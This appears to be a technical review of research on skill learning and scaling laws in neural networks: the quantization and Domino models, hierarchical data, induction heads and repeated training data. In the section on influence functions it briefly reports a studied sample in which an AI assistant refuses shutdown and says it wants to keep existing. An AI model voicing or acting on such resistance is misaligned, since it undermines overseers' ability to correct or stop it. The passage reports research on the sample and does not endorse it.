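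They tested this with parity trees and networks of ten different widths. For three values of alpha, the measured parameter exponent came within 6% of the prediction. The experiment varies network size, but its data made more composite skills rarer by design. A wider network that only learned more skills from the frequency-ranked list would therefore produce the same exponent, whether or not width helps with composition. The experiment also assumes that composite skills need no more examples than simple ones. If the number of examples needed to learn the kth-ranked skill grew as k^0.4, their formula would give an alpha_D of 0.22 instead of 0.29 at alpha = 0.4.

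In another of their experiments, a ten-layer transformer that converted digits into number words got only 62% of answers right on numbers with zeros inside them, such as 3,002. A transformer of the same size got 89% right when it was trained with extra targets that represented the intermediate steps. The first network was large enough to learn this composite skill but lacked training that led it to those steps, and a larger model might have had the same problem.

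### Learning in sequence without a hierarchy

Networks can also learn skills one after another when the skills are independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned two unrelated parities, one of them ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer parity took only about twice as long to learn, though it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer parity just as it finished learning the common one.

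The proposed explanation is that the skills compete to determine the parameter updates. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill improves slowly, but the others don't slow it down. Sign gradient descent, a simplified version of the popular Adam optimizer, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. That gradient then vanishes, and the rare skill improves at full speed.

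The Domino model idealizes this process. Each skill takes the same time t_0, whatever its frequency, and learning starts when the previous skill is complete. After time t the network has learned t/t_0 skills. If use frequencies fall as k^-(alpha+1), the excess loss is proportional to t^-alpha. A network's room for skills is proportional to N, as in the quantization model, so

alpha_S = alpha_N = alpha

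At alpha = 0.4, the Domino model predicts an alpha_S of 0.40 and the quantization model predicts 0.29. The original parity experiment measured 0.45, which is closer to the Domino model's prediction. When Liu and colleagues repeated that experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings generally gave exponents between the two predictions.

Skills are learned in a strict sequence only if each is much more frequent than the next. When skill frequencies follow a power law, this holds for the first few skills at most, and in the simulations the learning of later skills overlapped. The Domino effect makes the order of learning weak evidence for a hierarchy. A model may learn to count before it learns to add because addition depends on counting, or because counting is more common in its training text.

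### How much data each level needs

The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues removes differences in frequency and leaves only composition. It generates artificial inputs from the top down, starting with one of n_c classes. It replaces the class with one of its m groups of s high-level features, then replaces each of those features with one of its m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, with every choice equally likely. Groups that can replace the same feature are synonyms. The network receives the s^L symbols at the bottom level and has to identify the class.

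An efficient solution is to learn which groups are synonyms and give them the same representation, much as one feature could represent a chess move in any notation. Within any given class, synonyms occur equally often, so a learner can find them by counting if it has enough examples to overcome chance variation.

To estimate how many, let v be the number of different features at each level. From a given class, there are about m^L/(mv) ways to produce a particular lowest-level group at a particular position. The rules are random, so this number varies between groups by a relative amount of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)), which is the signal. In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c m v) combine that class with that group, so the relative sampling noise is 1/√(P/(n_c m v)). The signal and the noise are equal when

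P = n_c × m^L

With eight classes, eight features per level, eight synonyms and three levels of pairs, P is 4,096, out of 16.8 million possible inputs.

In experiments from 2023, networks with more than L layers learned the task from about the predicted number of examples. At the same point, swapping synonyms stopped changing their internal representations. Networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length.

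So both depth and feature learning matter on this task. But the networks learned all the levels at about the same training-set size, rather than one level at a time as the data grew. Width was not a factor either, because Cagnetta and colleagues made the networks wide enough that extra width no longer helped. It is unclear how much depth matters for text. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss, which would be surprising if text required dozens of levels and each needed its own layer.

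The levels do separate when the task is to predict the last symbol of a sequence, as Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed. Neighbouring symbols come from the same low-level feature and correlate strongly. Distant symbols share only a high-level ancestor, so their correlation is weaker and takes more data to detect. To use correlations through level l, a network needs about

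P_l = v × m^(2l-1) / (1 - m/v^(s-1))

examples. With v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, the four levels need about 85, 1,400, 22,000 and 350,000 examples. Each further level takes m^2, or 16, times as many.

The transformers' loss fell in steps, at training-set sizes close to those predicted. Another test checked what convolutional networks had learned by changing the symbols generated by a hidden feature while keeping the feature the same. Once the training set exceeded P_l, the later layers hardly responded to such changes at level l. In this artificial language, more data therefore produces more abstract features, each representing many surface forms.

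The steps also add up to a power law. Each level multiplies the remaining loss by roughly m/v^(s-1), which is 1/4 in this example. Since the loss falls to a quarter with 16 times the data, the exponent is 0.5. With separate quanta, the power law arises because some quanta are rarer than others. Here all the rules are equally frequent, and the later steps take more data because the rules are composed.

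*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes the same recursive grouping of related strings in classifiers, next-token predictors and diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. Real language is less orderly than the paper's artificial languages because its phrases vary in depth, its rules vary in frequency, and the same words can have several structures. Cagnetta and Wyart leave the effect of parameter count to future work.

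### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply the argument about correlations to real text without assuming a tree. They use two measurable quantities. The first is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when a reader knows the previous n. The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart. They assume that both follow power laws:

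H_n - H_∞ ∝ n^-gamma

correlation strength ∝ n^-beta

In a training set of P tokens, the sampling noise in the correlations is proportional to P^(-1/2). A model can therefore use earlier tokens only up to the distance at which n^-beta falls to that level, which is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2 × beta))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within this distance, its excess loss is mainly the uncertainty that remains at n*. This is proportional to n* raised to the power -gamma, so

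alpha_D = gamma / (2 × beta)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are gamma = 0.325 and beta = 0.88, which give an alpha_D of 0.185. At these values, doubling the data extends the usable context by 48% and removes 12% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gamma = 0.265 and beta = 0.94 give an alpha_D of 0.141.

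They tested these predictions by training GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on both collections, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories. The measured exponents agreed well with the predictions, with 95% confidence intervals that overlapped the predicted ranges of 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025 over most of the data sizes where they expected the law to hold.

A more detailed test compared the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length n. Multiplying the loss by n^gamma and dividing the amount of data by n^(2 × beta) should make these curves coincide, and they roughly did. For the LLaMA-style models, the curves lined up better with a beta between 0.6 and 0.7, although the overall loss still agreed with the predicted exponent.

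The prediction has no free parameters, since neither gamma nor beta is adjusted to match the learning curve, but it still depends on trained networks. Long contexts are too varied to measure gamma by counting, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated it from the losses of models trained on the most data. Several architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating gamma as a property of the text. Beta for WikiText is less certain, at 0.94 ± 0.16, and describes only distances up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope.

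The theory concerns the amount of data, not model size. The noise depends on how much text there is, so it is the same for a larger network trained on the same text. The experiments used models that were large enough and trained enough that data was the only limit. A network too small to exploit all the detectable correlations might gain from extra parameters, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

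A longer usable context also doesn't necessarily mean more abstract features. In the random hierarchy model, a network must represent higher-level features to use distant symbols efficiently, and Cagnetta and Wyart observed such representations. The 2026 tests, however, measured only losses, and the usable context reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to do worse because they would learn too slowly within the usable context. If so, the exponent depends on feature learning, but the matching exponents don't show which features the models learned.

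### Related text in small and large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared language models of different sizes. An influence function estimates how a model's response would change if a given passage appeared once more in its training data. Ranking passages by influence helps show what the model generalizes from. The model may be matching surface patterns if the top passages share words with the response, but it is probably using something more abstract if they share only a theme.

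In one response they studied, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says that it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of tokens with this response but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These passages shared few tokens with the response.

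Larger models typically generalized more abstractly in other cases too, and the most abstract influences tended to be in the middle layers. But influence fell to nearly zero when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of key phrases in a passage. A model that had fully abstracted a fact from its wording would be less sensitive to their order.

The method describes small changes to the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. They also searched only a fraction of the training text and left out the attention layers. The results therefore show that the two models respond differently to similar evidence. They do not establish how the larger model acquired its abstract features, or whether the smaller model lacks those features or just represents them with more interference.

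Later work has not settled the question. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of small GPT-2-style models, reports a similar trend for some grammatical patterns. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", which must match an earlier noun, influence functions identified more related structures as scale increased. The paper predicts less change for patterns learnable from surface form, such as sentences beginning "there is". But the study trained each model only once, and influence estimates are known to vary between runs.

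By contrast, the full title of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) states that data influences models consistently across scale. The paper describes its closest predecessor as a method that uses a small language model to choose training text for larger ones. That method could only work if much the same text is useful at both sizes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Grosse and colleagues' result, because a collection of text can help both models on average even if individual passages affect a particular response for different reasons in each.

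Grosse and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence here that larger language models generalize more abstractly, but it doesn't establish that size is the cause. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, even on the same text, and a smaller model might generalize just as abstractly if more data or training brought it to that loss. Comparing large and small models at equal loss, as Huang and colleagues did for rare tasks, would help separate the effect of size from that of lower loss.

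The random hierarchy model would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train networks of equal depth but different widths, with more than enough data and training time, and check which levels of the hierarchy each one represents. If narrow networks learned the lower levels but never the upper ones, even with all the rules equally frequent, their size would be limiting how abstract their features could become. If they eventually learned every level, a larger network's advantage on such data would be that it learns faster.

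## Induction heads: a circuit visible in the loss curve

Researchers know how induction heads work and can test any model for them, so they can check whether a small model lacks the circuit when a larger one has it. Influence functions can't establish whether a feature is missing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed the circuit's formation in 34 language models and argued that it explains a bump in the loss curve early in training. If so, it is a rare link between a known circuit and the overall loss.

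### Why the circuit needs two layers

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position it computes a query, a key and a value from that position's vector. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at the current and earlier positions, and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. It then adds their values to the current position's vector.

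Take the text "Ada Lark met Tom. Ada", and suppose that each word is one token. An induction head makes "Lark" more likely as the next token, in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "Lark" now records that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "Ada" matches this record. The head attends to "Lark" and copies it, which raises the score of "Lark" as the next token.

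Unlike a stored table of common word pairs, the circuit works even if the training text never contained "Ada Lark", because the head copies whatever followed "Ada" earlier in the context.

One layer is not enough, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and cannot use each other's output. In the first layer, the key at "Lark" depends only on "Lark" and its position, so it would be the same if "Tom" had come before it instead of "Ada". Attending to the first "Ada" doesn't help either, because information only flows forward through the text and the vector there contains nothing about what came next. A one-layer model can make every earlier token more likely to recur, but it can't pick out the one that followed "Ada".

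Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different route to the same result. An earlier head copies the *position* of the first "Ada" to the second, and the induction head attends to the position after the first. This route also takes two layers.

### Two scores

An induction head has to attend to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, and it has to copy them. The prefix-matching score measures the first ability. Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured the fraction of a head's attention that went to those tokens. Using random tokens rules out heads that rely on familiar phrases. A second score, from -1 to 1, measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to rather than the logits of other tokens.

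The in-context learning score measures how much a model gains from having more text to read:

score = loss at the 500th token - loss at the 50th token

They averaged it over 10,000 passages. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is -0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The figures below leave out the minus sign, so a larger number means more in-context learning.

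### The transition early in training

Most of the 34 models were small, with one to six layers. Some had only attention layers, and others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In every standard model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window of training and then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens overall, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. In the largest models it was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump where the loss fell faster than just before or after. The curve flattened steadily everywhere else. Standard one-layer models showed none of these changes.

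The changes in loss on individual tokens are also consistent with induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" during the window when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A circuit that copies whatever followed the same token last time would explain that mistake, while a general improvement in predicting English would not.

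Still, the coincidence in time could have another cause. Models may learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would allow induction heads and several other circuits to form together. The timing is also much less precise for the six larger models. Researchers saved snapshots of these models each time the number of training steps doubled, so only about one falls inside the window.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

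To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the whole job. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

new key at j = s × k_j + (1 - s) × k_(j-1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at "Lark" can now contain "Ada" without any help from an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. So in small models this one ability is enough to produce the jump. Larger models could still rely on further mechanisms.

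The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model and measuring the effect. For each head, the researchers ran the model once and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran it again with that head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns held fixed. They did this more than 50,000 times in the small models. In those that were attention-only, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They didn't ablate the six larger models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

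MLP layers make ablations harder to interpret. In an attention-only model, the final scores are nearly a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head shows how much that head contributes. In a model with MLP layers, removing a head can also disturb later neurons that have little to do with in-context learning.

The authors graded their evidence for two claims, that induction heads produce some of a model's in-context learning and that they produce most of it.

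| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models with MLP layers and found heads with induction scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in all of them, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. Removing the strongest head clearly reduced copying in three models, from the OPT and Pythia families, but had little effect in GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer reduced copying at least as much. The circuit is therefore common, but in-context copying in these models also depends on other components.

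A circuit can be important even if removing one head has little effect, because other heads may do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed this in a two-layer network trained on an artificial task. Its strongest induction head could solve 98% of the examples alone, yet removing that head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the weaker heads together could make up for its loss.

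### What the circuit explains about scale

Kaplan and colleagues found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling law as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that the missing induction heads are the reason. If they are right, the absence of one known circuit changes a scaling curve. But a one-layer model lacks every circuit that needs two attention layers, so this exception alone doesn't show that induction heads are responsible. A better test would be to train one-layer models of several widths with smeared keys and see whether their losses fall on the curve for deeper models.

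Among models with at least two layers, the circuit explains much less of the difference between sizes. After the transition, the in-context learning score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The score also varied little among the larger models when Olsson and colleagues compared other positions with the last token of an 8,192-token context. Larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss fell by roughly the same amount at every size. The researchers suggest that larger models may know more about the world and so need less information from the text.

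A contribution that is the same at every size can't produce a power law in size. The simplest reading is that small and large models share the induction circuit, and larger models get their lower loss from something else. The constant score doesn't prove this, because larger models already have a lower loss at the 50th token. They have already made the easy predictions, so reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats may require mechanisms that small models don't have. Nobody has explained why the larger models' extra ability would so exactly offset the extra difficulty.

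Induction heads don't seem to get much better in larger models either. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. As size increased, the highest induction score in a model rose slightly, while the average score of its top 2% of heads fell slightly. Induction heads therefore offer little evidence that larger networks learn better features, if "better" means copying random tokens more accurately.

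### Heads that match by meaning

A better version of the circuit might instead match tokens that are similar in meaning. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of 40 that helps with translation. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next, even where the word order differed. On random tokens the same head behaved like an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, though its copying score was only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further.

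Another head worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. There are four types, so evenly spread attention would put about 25% on those lines.

Ordinary matching and copying could explain both heads. By layer 7, the vectors for an English word and its French translation may share a feature for their meaning. A match-and-copy head that reads this feature will match across languages. The improvement would then come from the features in earlier layers, which would fit the view that larger models build more abstract features from simpler ones. Olsson and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis, because they could not reverse-engineer heads in models with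 MLP layers. Their examples all come from one large model, so they don't show that smaller models lack such heads.

The plain copying rule may be incomplete in small models too. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his group had replaced an induction head's attention in two-layer attention-only models with a simple rule that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would have added, and matching on the last two tokens as well recovered another 10%. The group also found that the heads' copying included some semantically similar tokens, so approximate copying doesn't require billions of parameters.

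Later work suggests that separate heads may often handle matching by meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases rather than single tokens and are responsible for translating words. Token-level heads are needed for copying nonsense verbatim. When the researchers removed them, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The two kinds work in parallel, so the concept-level heads look more like an additional circuit than a refinement of the old one.

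### How the parts come together

Singh and colleagues examined why the circuit forms so suddenly. They gave a network two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a randomly chosen label, and then a third image from one of the two classes. The network had to output the matching label. For a while it did no better than guessing between the two labels, and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%.

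They split the circuit into three parts: the previous-token step, the match and the copy. They then retrained the network with some of these parts held at their ideal behaviour from the start, which they call clamping. The network learned smoothly, without a plateau, when only the copy was left to learn, and nearly as smoothly when only the match was left. When two or more parts were left, the plateau and sudden drop returned.

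Singh and colleagues' toy model of this process multiplies three quantities, so it has a plateau for the same reason as Nam and colleagues' model, which multiplies two weights. Adding more image classes delayed the matching part of the circuit, and adding more labels delayed the copying part.

All eight heads in this network's second layer showed some induction behaviour. When the researchers kept only one of them active throughout training, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, but took longer. The extra heads helped the network learn faster, but a smaller network could learn the same circuit. On a task like this, comparing the two networks midway through training could suggest that the smaller one lacks an ability when it only needs more time.

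In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the order and timing in a simplified two-layer transformer. The context contains n pairs of items and labels, and the model has to recall the label for one item. The model has 28D² parameters, where D is the length of each item's vector. They proved that training changes the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the model's size. In experiments, three of the 19 formed the induction head, and training only those three gave almost the same learning curve.

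The three parts emerge in the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them:

1. Copying comes first, after a time proportional to n. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, and the correct label has a share of about 1/n in that average, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly.
2. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to n². It depends on the faint record of each item that untrained attention in the first layer leaves at its label. That record also has a strength of about 1/n, so the push towards matching is proportional to 1/n².
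3. The previous-token step comes last. Once the other two are in place, the gradient for it is strong and it forms quickly.

The total time is therefore proportional to n², so doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long. D doesn't appear in the formula, which agrees with the finding that models of very different sizes go through the transition at about the same point. This is weak support, because the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the inputs are perpendicular to each other, and the timing calculation lets only the three parameters learn. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still treats when and why the heads form in natural text as an open question.

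It is also unclear whether the timing depends on tokens or on updates to the weights. Olsson and colleagues' models all used about a million tokens per update until the window began, so their results can't separate the two. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) trained three models with different batch sizes, and all of them learned basic copying after about 38,000 updates despite having read different amounts of text, which suggests that the timing depends on updates. The number of updates varies between studies, though, since the small models in the 2022 study made the transition after only 1,000 to 3,000.

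### Other heads in larger models

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, which is narrower than what the 2022 score measures. The prompt gives several examples of a task, such as ten words each paired with its opposite, and the model has to answer a new case. Yin and Steinhardt tested how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads and how much on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the prompt is demonstrating. They identified function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt, so that it no longer demonstrated the task, and inserting a head's average output from intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

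Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap. But heads that score high on one measure also tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can remove some function-vector heads by accident. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects, and the gap widened with model size.

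In models above about 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads changed Olsson and colleagues' 2022 score more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank as models grew. The original result therefore partly holds for that score, but it does not extend to few-shot learning in larger models. Their suggestion that induction heads might produce most in-context learning at every size now looks too strong.

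Larger models thus rely more on a different kind of head, the function-vector head, for few-shot accuracy. This is weaker evidence for new features over cleaner ones than it first appears, because most of the models tested have such heads and function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size.

### Why other learning need not be abrupt

In the Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and their induction scores declined slowly as the new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction circuit helps models learn the more complex function-vector circuit. They found no single transition for function-vector heads like the one for induction, though they examined only eight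 checkpoints and could have missed short jumps.

Induction heads are also an unusual sample, because text repeats itself so often that a circuit for copying affects enough tokens to show up in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. The smooth remainder of the curve could therefore consist of many small jumps, as Michaud and colleagues propose, or of gradual improvements. The experiments with clamped parts give a reason to expect some of each, since learning was abrupt when several parts had to develop together and smooth when only one was missing. An ability that needs just one change to an existing circuit might then improve gradually.

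A jump during training also doesn't imply a jump with model size. In the quantization model, a skill as widely useful as copying would be near the top of the list, so even small networks would learn it. Consistent with this, the 2022 study found induction heads in every standard model with two or more layers. To support the claim that larger networks learn *more* skills, researchers would need to find circuits for skills further down the list that form in large models but never in small ones, however long the small ones train.

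## Repeated training data and the loss of copying circuits

Olsson and colleagues (2022) observed induction heads forming as models improved. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) instead repeated part of the training text, which made models worse than their size would predict, and then checked what had happened to the induction heads. If a model that performs worse than its size would predict also loses a known circuit, that circuit may be part of the reason larger models do better.

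### A small sample, read many times

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of these tokens came from text used only once, and the other 10% came from a small random sample of the same text, used many times. The sample could be 1% of the training budget used 10 times, 0.1% used 100 times or 0.01% used 1,000 times, so the repeated share stayed at 10% while the number of repeats changed. They also varied the repeated share from 1% to 90%, and the model size over three orders of magnitude.

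Repeating a large sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times, but the damage peaked in between. Hernandez and colleagues treat this as a case of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as training continues or models grow. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss followed this pattern within single training runs. At 50%, it went through a long plateau instead of rising. The peak came roughly when the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, meaning that the model had nearly memorized it.

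### Effective model size

To express the damage in parameters, Hernandez and colleagues trained control models of many sizes on unique text and fitted a power law to their losses. The effective size of a damaged model is the size at which this law gives the same loss. If the law is L(N) = (N_c/N)^alpha, then

effective size / actual size = (loss of a control model of the same size / loss of the damaged model)^(1/alpha)

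With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a loss 5% higher halves the effective size.

In the best-known case, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 0.1% of its data 100 times, so the repeats made up 10% of its training tokens. The abstract of the 2022 paper puts its effective size at 400 million parameters, but the results section describes its loss as nearly that of a 340-million-parameter model, so its effective size may have fallen by slightly more than half. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have raised the loss far less. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, training on 90 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while Hernandez and colleagues put the gap between 800 million and 400 million parameters at roughly 0.2 nats.

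Larger models reach the peak after fewer repeats. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters fell to 0.55 times their actual size, while a model with 1 billion recovered to 0.8 times. With 122 repeats, models stayed on the scaling law up to about 100 million parameters and then diverged from it, with the worst damage at around 1 billion. Hernandez and colleagues fitted power laws to the edges of the damaged region, where the effect is half its maximum:

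lower edge = 4.2 million × N^-0.56 repeats

upper edge = 51 million × N^-0.50 repeats

The paper prints the exponents as 56 and 50, but only the values used here match its other results. For 800 million parameters, the region runs from about 40 to 1,800 repeats. The fits were noisy, and they would have to hold at hundreds of billions of parameters for the lower edge to reach two repeats.

### When repetition is harmless

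Later work found that moderate repetition of a whole dataset does little harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models for several epochs, or full passes over the data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on four times as much text. Further epochs helped until about the sixteenth, after which the gains faded quickly. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the fitted lower edge for a model of that size is about 11 repeats.

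Regularization matters too, and Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty to Hoffmann and colleagues' law. In its simplest form it is

penalty = P × R × N/U

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra epochs and P a fitted constant. Strong weight decay, ten times the usual setting, reduced P by about 70%. How much harm a given number of repeats does is therefore partly a matter of how the model is trained.

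Another weakness of the original experiment was that it trained all its models on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, corrected this by increasing the text in proportion to model size, again with 10% repeated tokens. Loss still peaked, at about 1,400 repeats for the model with 34 million parameters and 155 for the one with 344 million. At its peak, the larger model's loss matched that of a clean run with 67% of the computing power. Because computing power grows as N² in this setup, that clean model would have about 82% as many parameters. This reduction is milder than the halving found in 2022, but the model was smaller, and the wasted share of computing power grew with size.

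*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more reassuring for developers who deliberately repeat data from a scarce domain. It concludes that if the amount of text per parameter stays fixed, a number of repeats that is safe for a small model is probably safe for a larger one. It looks for the best number of repeats for a particular domain, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the worst number for text in general. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), larger models overfitted a small German dataset faster than smaller ones but still reached a lower loss on German.

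### Does memorization use up the model's capacity?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the peak occurs where a model can memorize the sample but needs a large part of its capacity to do so. A larger sample would be too big to memorize, and a smaller one would use little of the model's capacity.

They back this with a rough calculation of what training rewards. Suppose an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats on everything. If it memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly but gets as bad as a 400-million-parameter model on the rest, its average training loss is

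0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the trade lowers the overall loss. By the same reasoning, with 3% repeats the loss on other text can rise by only about 0.06 nats, which is a 1.25-fold cut in effective size on these round figures. The measured cut was at most 1.15-fold. The calculation gives roughly the right limits when the repeated share is small, but it doesn't explain why the model can't memorize the sample and still predict other text just as well.

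A shortage of storage space is a doubtful explanation for the damage from repeated data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives 2.9 billion bits for 800 million parameters. The repeated sample had 100 million tokens. At 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, memorizing all of it would take about 290 million bits, a tenth of the model's capacity. Yet the damage was equivalent to losing half the model's parameters. The gap is wider in Chudnovsky and colleagues' models, where the same calculation gives less than 2% of capacity at the peak. Storage may be much less efficient after a hundred repetitions than the 3.6-bit figure implies, but it would have to be several times less efficient for a storage shortage to explain the damage.

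How fast a model memorizes may matter as well as how much it can store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that larger models memorize a given dataset faster because the dataset fills a smaller fraction of their capacity, which could explain why their peak comes after fewer repeats. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), one transition between memorizing and generalizing depends on which circuit forms first, and another probably depends on how much the network can represent.

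Memorized examples can displace features in a toy model. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained Elhage and colleagues' small network, which has two hidden dimensions, on limited data. The network assigned directions to individual examples when it had few of them, and represented five features as a pentagon when it had many. Test loss had a bump between the two regimes. In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network represented that example alongside four general features and suppressed the fifth. A language model has far more than two dimensions, so memorizing one passage need not displace a whole feature.

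Memorization can also depend on general circuits. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the circuits that language models use when they memorize noisy examples in reasoning tasks, and found that the circuits for general reasoning appeared to be subsets of those for memorized answers. In such cases, memorization adds to a general circuit rather than replacing it.

### Damage to copying

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times in a row. They gave copying an effective size of its own by comparing this loss with that of the control models. At the worst number of repeats, they found the following for models with 3% repeated data:

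| Measure | Reduction in effective size |
|---|---|
| Test loss | at most 1.15-fold |
| Copying a paragraph | up to 3-fold |
| Prefix matching | 1.47-fold on average |

Copying worsened more than test loss at every share of repeated data. In two-layer models with 50% repeated data, loss at the peak did not fall as more copies of the paragraph appeared in the context. Shortening the paragraph from 1,463 characters to 125 made no difference, so difficulty with long contexts was not the cause.

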